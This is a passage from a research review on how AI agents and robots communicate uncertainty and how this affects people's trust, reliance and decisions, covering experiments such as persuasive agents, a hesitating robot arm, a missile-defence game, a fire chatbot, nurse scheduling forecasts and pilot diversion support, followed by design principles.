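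Elina's advantage over the plain agent may have come from the reasons it gave rather than from its face, praise or confident phrases. The plain agent gave no reasons, and the vehicle experiments found that reasons alone can help people accept correct advice.

In a second experiment, 24 people handled 50 updates with seven attributes each. The agent had no face and was always right, and its messages switched at random between the persuasive and plain styles. Half the participants answered with buttons marked "Agree with agent" and "Disagree with agent", and the other half with "Confirm" and "Not confirm".

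All the advice was correct, so people with the agreement buttons could have got everything right by agreeing every time. They still made fewer correct decisions than the other group (again only by a one-sided test) and felt significantly less comfortable. Liu and colleagues attribute this to reactance, the urge to resist when someone else seems to be taking over a decision. Across both groups, people rejected more than a quarter of the advice they responded to. The style of the messages had no overall effect on accuracy.

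### Why persuasion and honest doubt conflict

Persuasion aims to get advice accepted, whereas an uncertainty signal should get it accepted only when it deserves to be. Suppose an agent is right with probability p on two-option questions, and persuasion raises people's acceptance of correct and wrong advice by the same amount, d. The share of right decisions then changes by

d × p − d × (1 − p) = d × (2p − 1)

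If d is 10 percentage points, people make eight more right decisions per 100 with an agent that is right 90% of the time, and two fewer with one that is right 40% of the time. In both cases they are no better at telling correct advice from wrong advice.

Persuasion of this kind improves accuracy whenever the agent is right more than half the time. In the first file experiment, the agents were right on 64 of 72 updates (89%), and in the second the agent was never wrong. With agents this accurate, almost any design that made people agree more often would have looked good.

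Persuasion has a less favourable net effect if it raises acceptance of wrong advice more than of correct advice, as explanations did in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*. For example, if acceptance rose by 5 percentage points for correct advice and 20 for wrong advice, people advised by an agent that was right 75% of the time would make about one fewer right decision per 100 (0.05 × 75 − 0.20 × 25 = −1.25).

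Elina's phrases were also a poor signal of confidence. "Ideal choice" implies near certainty, and the researchers kept the style of the messages consistent even during the stretch when a third of the suggestions were wrong. Telling people that the agent had looked only at the date would have exposed all eight errors but also made the agent less persuasive. A developer who judged the agent by how often people accepted its advice would have had a reason to withhold that information.

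*Interacting with Intelligent Agents* (Liu, 2010), the dissertation that includes the file experiments, acknowledges that agents' suggestions inevitably affect how people behave and argues that understanding this influence will help reduce the risks.

### A robot arm that hesitates

An agent with a body can express doubt through movement. In *Robot-Assisted Decision-Making*, Schömbs, Pareek and colleagues (2024) compared a hesitating robot arm with a screen. Their 36 participants worked at a mock pill-packing station, where some pills might be defective after a factory mishap. The robot assessed a box of pills, showed how confident it was that the box was sound and put it in a package. The participant then decided whether to ship the package or send it for more testing.

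For half the participants, the arm hovered over a box before picking it up and then carried it more slowly when its confidence was lower:

Pause = 6 × (1 − confidence) seconds

Carrying time = 5 + 5 × (1 − confidence) seconds

At 19% confidence, the arm paused for 4.9 seconds and took about 9 seconds to carry the box. At 92%, it paused for half a second and took 5.4 seconds. The other participants saw 100 small pill boxes on a phone attached to the arm, and the number of bright boxes showed the robot's confidence. Everyone packed three batches of ten. The robot's confidence was mostly low (15% to 25%) in one batch, mostly high (90% to 99%) in another and 100% throughout the remaining one.

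| | Arm movement | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Packages shipped per batch of ten, on average | 7.0 | 4.7 |
| People who shipped all ten at 100% confidence | 12 of 18 | 7 of 18 |
| People who changed their mind at 100% confidence | 0 of 18 | 6 of 18 |

People shipped significantly more packages when the robot expressed its confidence through movement, probably because they couldn't see small doubts. In an online pretest with videos, people who saw the movement recognised low confidence 97% of the time, but high and full confidence only about half the time. With the pill-box icons, people were right 77% to 83% of the time at every level. Participants' comments fit this explanation. Those who saw the movement described the robot as either confident or not, while many of those with the screen set a threshold, such as 95%.

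The experiment can't show which group made better decisions, because the boxes had no true state to check the decisions against. Schömbs and colleagues counted shipping as correct only when the robot was 100% confident. If its confidence were calibrated, 8 in 100 boxes rated 92% would be defective. A movement that looks almost the same at 92% and 100% would then be a poor warning for medicine, though it might be good enough for sorting cheap goods. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the displays.

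Several people distrusted the robot when its screen showed 100% for ten boxes in a row, and one thought something "went wrong" to make it overconfident. They had no way to check whether all the boxes were sound.

A pause can also be ambiguous. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) notes that hesitation is the movement researchers have studied most directly as a sign of a robot's uncertainty. It argues that existing work seldom separates confidence from related states, such as curiosity, fear or complete disengagement, and proposes a common set of movement features that researchers can vary systematically. It also describes a method for making a robot's movement show what the robot is trying to do and the physical reason it can't. Like a clarifying question, such a movement would show that there is a problem and what it is.

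An agent with a face and voice can also express uncertainty by glancing away or saying "maybe". *Natural Expression of a Machine Learning Model's Uncertainty* (2024) describes a way to give such cues to a virtual agent, an animated character on a screen. The researchers collected signs of uncertainty from people, transferred them to videos of the character and asked online workers how uncertain it seemed. They then trained a model on these ratings to generate similar behaviour, and evaluated how faithful it was and how well it generalised. Even if its behaviour is convincing, the agent still has to look uncertain when its advice is likely to be wrong.

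### Mistakes that people can anticipate

People also learn about an agent's weaknesses by watching it fail. For *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Daronnat (2021) built a game in which a person and an agent defend cities from missiles. The agent moves the crosshair towards a target, and the person fires and can take over aiming at any time. The less time people spend aiming, the more they rely on the agent.

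In the first study, 30 people played with agents of different accuracy. Two of the agents hit about 70% of the missiles when they played alone, and two hit about 30%. One agent in each pair had a consistent bias, such as aiming above and to the right of the target, while the other erred in random directions.

| | Missiles hit | Seconds spent aiming | Workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 64% | 25.1 | – |
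| 70% agent, predictable errors | 82% | 5.3 | 51 |
| 70% agent, unpredictable errors | 72% | 10.6 | 57 |
| 30% agent, predictable errors | 60% | 24.2 | 66 |
| 30% agent, unpredictable errors | 58% | 27.7 | 69 |

With the 70% agents, predictable errors led to significantly more hits, less time spent aiming, lower workload and higher trust. With the 30% agents, people reported significantly lower workload when errors were predictable, but not significantly higher trust.

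People can correct for an agent's errors if they know the direction, which a confidence figure doesn't show. A car buyer can subtract €500 if an agent always values cars €500 too high, but not if its valuations are sometimes €500 too high and sometimes €500 too low, although both agents might report the same confidence. Language models may also have error patterns that people can learn, such as GPT-4.1's tendency to switch to look-alike puzzle pieces. But players of the missile game saw the result of every shot, while someone who buys a car every few years has little chance to learn how an agent errs.

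The second study compared types of error. Its 24 participants played with an agent that hit about 80% of missiles and with three others that malfunctioned for 30 seconds in every two minutes. One stopped moving, one aimed far off target, and one swung between targets without settling on any.

| | No fault | Stops moving | Aims far off | Swings between targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missiles hit | 89% | 87% | 86% | 85% |
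| Seconds spent aiming | 10.4 | 13.2 | 13.4 | 15.3 |
| Trust rating | 64 | 44 | 47 | 45 |

People scored significantly higher with the agent that stopped than with the one that swung between targets (0.73 versus 0.70) on a measure that combined hits and wasted shots. Daronnat concludes that no input is usually better than indecisive or inaccurate input. A motionless crosshair makes it obvious that the person needs to take over. But the evidence is modest, because the gap was small and the number of missiles hit did not differ significantly between the agents. Trust ratings were about equally low for all three faulty agents, so they would not have shown which fault people handled best.

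None of these agents displayed its confidence, so the studies can't show whether doing so would add to what people learn from experience. The agent that stopped did so on a schedule, not because the shot was difficult. An agent that stopped only when it was likely to miss would probably be more useful.

People's reliance can also change when the agent stays the same. In a third study, with 96 people, Daronnat hid parts of the screen. One version showed only a small area around the crosshair. People trusted and relied on the agent more when they could see least, even though they did worse at the game. This was reasonable, because the agent was as accurate as before and they could see much less themselves.

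### A chatbot that sounds human

Human-like wording might make people trust a chatbot more, or make its doubts easier to accept. In *Judging interactions of a Chatbot*, Kellij and Kerstholt (2025) tested both ideas at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. Their 606 participants watched a two-minute video in which a first responder asks a chatbot about a building fire. The chatbot used either human-like or machine-like language.

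A third of the participants learned nothing about the chatbot's reliability, and a third learned that it was right about 75% of the time. The rest also learned this and saw its statements in two colours, dark blue for about 75% certainty and light blue for about 25%.

| Trust in the chatbot (1–7) | Human-like wording | Machine-like wording |
|---|---|---|
| No reliability information | 4.97 | 4.94 |
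| General figure of 75% | 4.73 | 4.71 |
| General figure and colours | 4.81 | 4.77 |

Neither the wording nor the reliability information significantly affected trust, and there was no sign that they worked better together. They also did not significantly change whether people said they would send a team into the building, wait for help or do nothing.

This is weak evidence that such factors don't matter, because many participants barely noticed them. Only 51% of those who received the general figure, and 62% of those who also saw colours, remembered any information about reliability. Participants rated the human-like chatbot 3.1 and the machine-like one 2.9 on a five-point scale of how human it seemed. They also watched someone else's conversation and had no money or safety at stake.

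The study did find a difference in memory. With human-like wording, people scored 5.6 out of 7 on questions about the video when they had no reliability information, 5.0 when they had the general figure, and 4.8 when they also had the colours. With machine-like wording, the information made no significant difference. Kellij and Kerstholt had not predicted this and call for a replication. If the result is replicated, the effect would be a drawback in an emergency, where people need to remember what they have read.

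In the fire study, the doubt came from instructions and colours rather than the chatbot's own words, so the study doesn't show what happens when a human-like chatbot voices its own doubts. In the medical experiment, the phrase "I'm not sure, but", which both hedges and sounds human, seemed to prompt people to check.

### Doubt from chance and doubt from ignorance

The best response to the same percentage can differ depending on why the agent is unsure. Suppose an agent is 60% sure that the €9,000 car will not need a €1,000 repair this year. If most of its doubt comes from not having seen the service record, the buyer might spend an hour getting the record and cut her risk from 40% to 10%, which would save her 0.30 × €1,000 = €300 on average. If the doubt comes from chance, such as whether a part of that age happens to fail, the hour would save her nothing, and she might do better to buy a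 warranty.

People seem to notice the stated cause of an AI's uncertainty. In the medical experiment, those who read "I'm not sure" blamed the AI's limitations more often than those who read "It's not clear". But the phrases also differed in how personal they sounded, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the cause. A cleaner test would change only the stated cause, keep the percentage and style the same, and count how often people check the AI's answer.

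Technical labels would make such a test harder to interpret. Kirchhof and colleagues found that popular definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. Telling the buyer that "the service record would settle this" avoids the problem because it gives her something she can do.

### The factors compared

The table also includes reasons for the advice and the placement of uncertainty marks, two factors from earlier experiments. Only the experiments on reasons and on human-like wording varied the factor independently of whether an uncertainty signal was present. Where the factor is the form of the signal itself, the last column gives the comparison the researchers made.

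| What researchers varied | What they measured | Direction of the effect | Tested together with an uncertainty signal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive style, with a face and reasons | Correct decisions, speed | More correct decisions overall, but more compliance with misleading advice | No |
| Buttons that mention the agent | Correct decisions, comfort | Less comfort and probably fewer correct decisions | No |
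| Robot movement or a screen | Packages shipped, trust | More shipped with movement, no clear change in trust | Two forms of signal, with no group without one |
| Predictable or random errors | Hits, time spent aiming, workload, trust | Better on all four with a fairly reliable agent | No |
| Type of error | Hits, time spent aiming, trust | Stopping did slightly less harm than indecision | No |
| How much the person can see | Hits, reliance, trust | More reliance and trust when the person saw least | No |
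| Human-like or machine-like wording | Trust, intended action, memory | No clear change in trust or action, possibly worse memory when combined with reliability information | Yes, with and without reliability information |
| "I'm not sure" or "It's not clear" | Agreement, accuracy, trust | Accuracy rose clearly only with "I'm not sure" | Two forms of signal and a group without one |
| Reasons for the advice | Accuracy, workload, trust | More accurate, mainly through accepting correct advice | Yes, with and without a confidence rating |
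| Marks on words, reasoning or the whole answer | Agreement, accuracy, checking | No gain in accuracy, less checking with marks on reasoning | Three forms of signal and a group without one |

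## Why few studies have examined uncertainty in dialogue

Researchers varied only two of the ten factors just compared independently of an uncertainty signal, and participants could not reply to the agent in either case. Experiments on uncertainty signals are no longer rare, but in most of them a person sees one piece of advice with a score or phrase attached and makes one decision about it. There are few studies where the person can reply to the agent, use it for weeks, or lose something by being wrong.

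### What reviewers have counted

*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 trials from January 2023 to June 2026 that compared people's decisions with and without an algorithm's help. Every trial gave at least one person help more than once, but few measured whether the effect of that help changed with use. An AI tool made the first pass through the papers, and Wang then corrected its coding of repeated use for 36 trials, so the repeated-use count may still be slightly off.

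Raees and Papangelis reviewed a smaller set of 22 studies, which are closer to this report's subject because they all measured appropriate reliance. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) examined how 97 studies paid online crowd workers to make decisions with AI.

| What the reviewers counted | Number | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Trials in a laboratory or with invented cases | 206 of 274 | Wang and Baiocchi |
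| Trials that measured effects of repeated use | 51 of 274 | Wang and Baiocchi |
| Reliance studies with novices or crowd workers | 20 of 22 | Raees and Papangelis |
| Reliance studies with a simulated AI | 7 of 22 | Raees and Papangelis |
| Crowd-worker studies with both basic pay and a bonus, among those that described pay | 47 of 88 | Kaur and colleagues |

None of these figures counts studies of live conversations, so the evidence that such studies are scarce is indirect. Raees and Papangelis conclude that researchers have seldom studied people who can contest or change an AI's advice. Wang and Baiocchi included only trials with yes-or-no decisions or numerical judgements, which excludes most of what people do with a chatbot. Some studies have used live exchanges, including the one in which people solved puzzles with GPT-4.1 and the one with questions about smart locks. But the puzzle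 study did not vary how the agent expressed doubt, and the smart-lock assistant asked either two questions or none.

Repeated use matters because the effect of a signal can wear off. Wang and Baiocchi split the effect of an algorithm's help at any given time into two parts:

Total effect = immediate effect + habituation effect

The immediate effect is the difference the help makes to someone who has never had it. The habituation effect is the further difference from having had it all along. Suppose hedges add six right decisions per 100 for newcomers, but after two months of daily hedges people skim past them and lose five of the six. The total effect is then one more right decision per 100. A 20-minute experiment, like the one with medical questions, would measure an effect closer to six than to one.

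Wang and Baiocchi also define a skilling effect, which is the difference in performance between people who had help and then lost it and people who never had it. The income experiment measured something similar and found that people's confidence stayed closer to the agent's after the agent was removed.

Real consequences are rarer still in experiments with crowd workers. Kaur and colleagues point out that payment can replace the stakes of the imagined decision as the main motive. A participant paid a flat fee loses nothing by approving a wrong dose. Experiments with real stakes are possible, though. Wang and Baiocchi describe one in which a judge decided whether to release defendants before trial and had an algorithm's help in a random selection of cases.

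### Agents without a usable estimate of their own doubt

To study how an agent should express doubt, researchers need an agent whose doubt helps identify its mistakes. The experiments suggest that a lack of such agents contributed to the shortage of studies, although none of the reviews names this as a cause. Researchers planted the errors in the handwritten pages, placed the medical hedges at random, and put the most effective puzzle hedges on placements they knew to be wrong. When the puzzle agent's own probabilities determined where it hedged, the hedges did little to distinguish its wrong placements from its correct ones.

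The difficulty of estimating uncertainty explains the shortage of studies better for conversation than for simple predictions. Classifiers have long produced probabilities, and Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that a developer could correct these with one parameter. Uncertainty in free text is harder to estimate because the agent can be unsure of one claim, of the whole answer or of the question. Methods for combining explanations with uncertainty estimates are also fairly new. In *Concerning Uncertainty*, Löfström, Löfström and colleagues (2026) found 46 papers on these methods up to April 2025, 39 of which date from 2023 or later.

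### Conversations that take different paths

In a live conversation, each participant may see something different. If a person can accept the agent's message, ask for a reason or restate the request at each of five turns, there are 3⁵ = 243 possible conversations, before counting variation in the agent's replies. An experiment with 200 people would have fewer participants than possible conversations.

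Researchers can avoid the problem by fixing the agent's words in advance. They can simulate the agent, or show people recorded turns, as Poelitz and colleagues did with the puzzles. Every participant then judges the same messages, but the researchers don't learn what the agent would have said next. Markus, Daling and colleagues (2025) state in *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* that researchers construct artificial scenarios to keep control of their experiments. The same motive probably keeps them away from live dialogue, though this is an inference.

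Dialogue is also hard to study because each turn can affect how people treat the next. In the medical experiment, people who saw first-person hedges did almost as well on the unhedged answers as on the hedged ones. If the hedges made them more careful with every answer, a researcher who compared only the hedged and unhedged answers within that group would have missed most of the benefit.

Wang and Baiocchi show that switching help on and off from one decision to the next biases results when people adapt in this way. Of the 274 trials they reviewed, 52 assigned help decision by decision. They propose starting and stopping the help at different times for different people, while some people always have it and others never do. This design would separate the immediate effect from habituation, but participants would have to stay long enough to form habits.

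### Seventy-two conditions

Suppose a researcher wants to compare three forms of signal (a number, a phrase and a colour) at three levels of detail (single words, steps in the reasoning and the whole answer). The agent can be more or less reliable, the stakes can be high or low, and the users can be novices or experts. The number of conditions is

3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72

With 40 people in each of 72 groups, the experiment needs 2,880 participants, 1,440 of whom would have to be experts. The total is more than nine times the average of about 309 in the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

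Some questions need fewer people than the total suggests. To estimate the average effect of expertise, a researcher can compare all the experts with all the novices, whatever signal they saw, and a few hundred people may be enough. But most of the useful questions are about combinations, such as whether a hedge helps experts as much as it helps novices. Answering that question means estimating the difference between two differences, each measured on half the sample. This estimate has four times the variance of the estimate of a simple effect, so detecting a difference of the same size takes about four times as many people.

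Most researchers therefore vary one or two factors at a time. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* notes that the few earlier studies of how language models communicate uncertainty mainly tested a single level of detail. The number of conditions may be the reason, but this is again an inference.

Even a modest study can shrink between planning and publication. Markus and colleagues proposed a customer service task with 150 employed participants in three groups, which would see uncertainty shown as arrows, as numbers, or not at all. Their 2026 experiment, which used emails and prewritten replies, had 104 participants in two groups and did not include the group that would see no uncertainty information.

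### Professionals are hard to recruit

*Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI* (2025) cites a survey by Lai and colleagues, who found that experts rarely take part in studies of AI-assisted decisions, even though the tasks often come from medicine, finance or criminal justice. The paper adds that novices tend to rely on AI advice while experts tend to dismiss it. If so, an expression of uncertainty that makes students appropriately cautious could lead a doctor to ignore good advice.

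Recent work still has this gap. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) tested an AI that gives advice only when it judges the advice would help. Its online participants made financial decisions, and the paper calls long-term research in professional settings a natural next step.

Dreslin and Baweja (2025), in *Yes, No, Maybe So*, wrote that it was unclear how analysts who assess threats interpret uncertainty from large AI models. They proposed interviewing analysts but had not yet begun. They also describe an experiment by Dhami and colleagues which suggests that even experts can interpret expressions of probability inconsistently. Intelligence analysts responded slightly more to differences between verbal expressions than to differences between visual ones, but they were inconsistent with both.

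### Sixteen hospital staff and an uncertain forecast

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, from October 2026, shows what research with professionals can add. Ward managers usually plan shifts four to ten weeks ahead. The researchers built a system that forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent over the next 30 days. Its model produced hourly forecasts, which the team grouped into early, late and night shifts after a design session with an experienced shift planner.

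They tested it with 16 staff in a room at a hospital. Twelve were ward managers or their assistants, and four were nurses. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses and thought aloud as they used three versions of the forecasts. The first showed a plain line, and the second added a shaded band that was wider where the forecast was less certain. The third, which always came last, also compared the previous month's forecasts with what had happened. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks, so even this working system did not produce the uncertainty it showed.

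The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for finding the right days. A score is high only if people name most of the right days and few wrong ones.

| | Line only | Line and band | Band and past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days that needed action | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Days with the least uncertain care demand | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Days with the most uncertain absences | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in own decisions (1–7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

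The planners could read the forecast but not its uncertainty. When asked for the most uncertain day, many looked for the highest point of the band instead of its widest part. An information button explained that the band's width showed the uncertainty, but planners kept making the mistake. Earlier studies had found that people understood such bands without explanation.

The planners' confidence fell significantly when the band appeared. Earlier studies had reported that such bands benefited people's confidence, and the researchers suggest their specialised users and setting may explain the difference. It is hard to tell whether the fall was good or bad, because the planners' accuracy on the questions common to all three versions did not change significantly and had no clear relation to their confidence. The researchers didn't test whether the planners would have made better shift plans with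 the band.

The planners' remarks were less ambiguous. Of 44 comments on the band and its explanation, 23 were negative, 16 neutral and five positive. This split is approximate because the researchers had trouble agreeing on how to classify remarks and settled the categories in a joint session. One participant asked "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another thought the information was of little use to an experienced planner, but said it could help in scheduling spare staff on days when absences were hard to predict.

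An online experiment with a few hundred people could have revealed the misreading and measured it more precisely. It would probably not have shown why the band seemed useless, because people recruited for ten minutes have no spare nurse to schedule, no colleagues whose wishes complicate the plan and no patients who suffer if the forecast is wrong. They would also be unlikely to raise one participant's worry that managers could use the optimised plans to justify cutting staff.

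The study did not involve dialogue, but some of the planners wanted it because they had questions that the display could not answer. Nine of the 16 wanted explanations, such as why the system had picked a particular date or why it could predict absences precisely on some days but not on others.

The researchers say their participants were hard to recruit, and 16 people from one hospital are too few to establish how planners in general interpret uncertainty. Some of the invented data also did not match the participants' own wards, which may have added to the confusion.

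### Different names for the same behaviour

Research on uncertainty is divided among several fields, and reviewers have identified this division as a problem. *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 92 papers on four sources of uncertainty: the data, the model, the explanation method and the person. Specialists in data quality, machine learning and human behaviour each studied their own part. Most papers covered only one source, although a conversation between a person and an agent can involve all four at once. The review also found little evidence on how uncertainty affects people's decisions.

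The fields also use terms differently. Löfström and colleagues could not tell which type of uncertainty 10 of the 46 papers they reviewed addressed, and found that some papers treated uncertainty and variance as the same thing. Most of the papers overlooked how people would perceive or use the explanations.

Measures of reliance also lack consistent names. Raees and Papangelis describe three competing schemes. When a person starts with a wrong answer and switches to the agent's correct one, this is called appropriate reliance in the first scheme, correct AI reliance in the second and beneficial over-reliance in the third. Readers who know only one scheme could think "beneficial over-reliance" describes a failure.

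Different measures can also give very different results for the same behavior. Suppose an agent gives correct advice on 100 questions. A person already has the right answer to 80 and keeps it, then switches to the agent's answer on seven of the other 20. One researcher reports that the person accepted 87% of the correct advice. Another counts only the questions on which the person and the agent first disagreed, and reports 35% (7 of 20). Both are correct, but someone comparing the two papers might conclude that one agent was far more persuasive. Of the 22 studies in the review, ten used the first kind of measure, ten used the second and two used the third scheme.

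### Attitudes are easier to record than behaviour

Researchers can add a trust questionnaire to almost any study, whereas measuring reliance requires many decisions with known right answers. In the trials that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, the median was 28 decisions per person. If the agent is right 75% of the time, only seven of those involve wrong advice, so one person's rate of overreliance can be measured only in steps of about 14 percentage points. The extra effort probably helps explain why some of the research mostly measures attitudes, although reviewers report the imbalance without giving that reason.

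Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, examined six studies and found that most recorded what people said about their trust. Only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues, deliberately introduced AI errors to see how people would react, and reliance fell less than trust did. None of the six formally tested whether people's reliance matched the system's accuracy. Six studies are a small and selective sample, but the pattern is consistent with experiments in which trust scores and decisions diverged.

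In the nurse scheduling study, trust scores were 4.97 with the plain line, 4.80 with the band and 5.00 with the band and past record. Neither these scores nor those from the other questionnaires differed significantly between versions. A researcher with only the questionnaires would have missed that the band lowered people's confidence and drew more complaints than praise.

Conversation makes behaviour even harder to measure. Raees and Papangelis note that text from generative AI often has no single right answer, and that most existing measures assume people either accept or reject advice. A planner who discusses a suggestion with an agent may accept part of it and change the rest. To judge that decision, a researcher might have to wait until the shift to see whether the ward had enough nurses.

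## Design principles that the experiments support

Designers have to decide how an agent expresses uncertainty before researchers have settled how people respond to it. Several groups have published guidance, but it is based mostly on literature reviews and expert judgement.

### What the published guidance rests on

*Uncertainties in complex dynamic environments* (Atoyan, Robert and Duquet, 2011) draws 19 guidelines from a literature review, with users such as air defence operators in mind. It recommends showing uncertainty continuously, because experienced people take in a situation before they decide. Operators should also be able to trace advice back to the raw data, since otherwise they can only accept or ignore it. Some guidelines go further than the evidence. One suggests that distorting an image to show uncertainty can improve performance, although the paper notes that nobody had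 yet tested whether blurred icons were useful.

*Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) classifies an agent's messages by what they reveal (the agent's state, its reasoning or what it expects), the kind of task step they concern (an immediate action, a short-term plan or a long-term goal) and the sense they rely on (sight, hearing or touch). This gives 27 kinds of message. For example, a delivery drone that beeps as it descends reveals its state during an immediate action through sound. The scheme is conceptual, and the paper illustrates it with three scenarios.

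*Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) condenses 106 papers into 14 principles. None is specifically about uncertainty signals, although some are relevant, such as setting accurate expectations. Three evaluators tried nine agents for about an hour and a half each and scored how well the agents followed the principles, from −2 to +2. ChatGPT averaged 1.14 and Character.ai −0.36. These scores don't show whether following the principles improves people's decisions.

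One of these principles puts consistency ahead of accuracy because people can adapt to systematic errors. The Daronnat work cited for it supports a weaker claim. In a missile game, predictable errors helped when two agents were equally accurate, but people still hit more missiles with an accurate, unpredictable agent than with an inaccurate, predictable one.

The sources also disagree about timing. Atoyan and colleagues want uncertainty shown at all times, while Li and colleagues would include it only when it matters to a decision or a risk. Zhu and colleagues warn that too much explanation makes people less efficient, and want agents to respond to users by default rather than interrupt them. The best timing probably depends on the work. Pilots in icing conditions benefited from continual updates because the situation changed as they flew. In a chat, each hedge adds text to read, and most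 answers may not need one.

In the medical experiment, "I'm not sure" was the only wording that clearly improved people's accuracy, although they more often blamed the AI's limitations when they read it. This is a reason to doubt another recommendation from Li and colleagues, which is to present uncertainty as help with a decision, not as a sign that the system is unreliable.

Much of the evidence behind such guidance comes from older, scripted agents. Zhu and colleagues argue that this evidence still applies because it reflects the relationship between person and agent, whatever the technology. That seems reasonable for a finding such as people's ability to correct a steady bias. It is less safe to assume this for findings about how closely people check advice, since a language model can write a fluent argument for a wrong answer.

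### Signal doubt only where the signal separates right from wrong

In the puzzle experiment, people judged placements much better when researchers put hedges only on errors than when hedges were based on the agent's own entropy.

Before any user sees a signal like this, a developer can test it on past answers by comparing the error rate among those the agent would have hedged with the error rate among all of them. The puzzle agent's entropy-based hedges would have failed this test. Poelitz and colleagues calculated that if three models had hedged whenever their entropy was above its median, they would have hedged 57% to 68% of wrong placements, but also 41% to 48% of correct ones. If half of all placements were wrong, and the rule hedged 60% of the wrong ones and 45% of the right ones, 57% of hedged placements would be wrong, barely more than the 50% overall.

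The medical experiment is the best counterexample, because even randomly placed hedges helped people who could look up the answers. There, a developer without a reliable signal of uncertainty could advise people to check every answer, which avoids implying that some answers are safer than others. When people have no other source, an unreliable signal may be worse than none.

### Say what the doubt is about

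U-Lens, which explained what might be wrong with each doubtful claim, helped people choose what to check better than plain sentence labels did.

However, showing people where the agent is uncertain is not enough. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, neither uncertainty marks on words nor those on reasoning made people more accurate. Participants disagreed about the word marks, which some described as an "attention guide".

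The principle seems most likely to hold when the agent names a fact that the person can check outside its answer. A car buyer who reads "The listing doesn't give the service history" knows what to look for, but she can't tell what to check from a red background behind the word "fair".

### Describe the action so that people can check it

When the puzzle agent described the piece it had placed, people caught more of its errors and accepted as many correct placements. They thought the agent sounded as confident as before, so the benefit didn't come from a more doubtful tone.

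The strongest contrary result comes from the simulated nuclear plant, where operators detected fewer deviations when they had separate displays of everything the agent was doing. A description of the agent's actions therefore needs to be short and placed near whatever the person will compare it with. The person also has to know what the right action would look like, as the puzzle participants did.

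The software should generate the description from a record of the action, such as the piece's number, because a model that has misread a piece could repeat the mistake in its own description.

### Give people something to do about the doubt

One of the hospital planners asked what to do with the uncertainty in the forecast. Atoyan and colleagues describe a study in which Lipshitz and Strauss examined 102 cases of decisions under uncertainty and found five ways people dealt with it. People gathered more information, filled the gaps with assumptions, weighed the options, prepared for a bad outcome or ignored the doubt.

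An agent can help with the first four by naming the missing fact, stating what it has assumed, showing the next best option or suggesting a reserve. For example, a planner who can't know which nurses will fall ill next month can still keep a spare nurse available.

Giving people an option doesn't guarantee that they will use it or benefit from it, as the optional display in the vehicle experiments showed. A suggested check is most likely to be worthwhile if it takes little effort compared with the harm it could prevent and adds information the agent didn't have.

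### Keep people checking after a question

In the smart-lock experiment, people missed more faults on the topics the assistant had asked about. That result shows the need for this principle, but the experiment did not test a remedy.

The same clarifying questions also saved people time and led them to accept sound answers more often, so telling everyone to recheck everything would lose much of the benefit. A narrower remedy would direct people's attention to the requirements that the question didn't settle. Zheng and colleagues cite research in which people were better at recognising flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about an AI's answer. They also cite evidence that people rely less on wrong advice when checking is more worthwhile. Neither approach is certain to work after a clarifying question, when people may already feel that the assistant has understood them.

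### Judge the design by decisions

How smooth a message feels and how unsure the agent sounds are both poor guides to whether the message helps people. The puzzle messages that felt smoothest helped people least. The two hedged versions scored almost the same for apparent confidence (59 and 57 out of 100), but only one clearly helped people.

Opinions can also change when decisions do not. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it carried an AI label, although the label affected neither their accuracy nor their reliance on the advice. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, comments on the whole-answer and reasoning marks were largely positive, but neither display improved accuracy.

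Satisfaction still matters when people can choose whether to use an agent. In the simulated home, the silent agent was almost as fast as the one that spoke selectively, but people trusted it less, and a real household might have switched it off. A developer could use ratings to predict whether people will keep using a design, and examine the decisions they make with it to determine whether it is worth using.

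Decisions are harder to score when several answers are defensible, so *Annie, Are You Okay?* separately records what people thought of the AI, whether they recognised its influence and how their decisions changed after its advice. These measures can reveal influence that people didn't notice, but not whether their new decisions were better.

### Helping with the steps of a decision

These principles mostly assume that the agent gives a finished recommendation. Zhang, Liu and Hußmann (2021), in *Forward Reasoning Decision Support*, question that assumption. A person given a recommendation has to reason backward from it to the facts, so in effect the system and the person each make the whole decision. In forward reasoning support, the person works from the facts towards a decision, and the system helps along the way.

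One paper proposes three tests of whether a design copes with uncertain output. People should be able to detect errors and to correct them, both with reasonable effort, and a single error should not ruin the result. Explanations address only detection. In one example, a tool guides doctors to regions of a tissue image that may contain a tumour. Its developers tuned it to miss as few tumours as possible, so a false alarm only means that the doctor looks at one more healthy region. The paper argues for this approach but does not test it.

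*Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) did test it, with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots had to choose another airport after an engine failure, after a passenger's heart attack and after their destination airport closed. They were in four groups of eight. The first group had a table of airports without AI, and the second had a table that recommended up to three. The third had coloured hints about possible problems at each airport throughout the flight. The fourth had hints during normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

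When Hamburg closed, the system recommended Hanover. Other diverted aircraft were filling Hanover, but the system did not consider traffic.

| | No AI | Recommendations | Hints | Hints, then recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose Hanover without considering traffic | 1 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Average time saved after the engine failure | – | 85 s | 99 s | 119 s |

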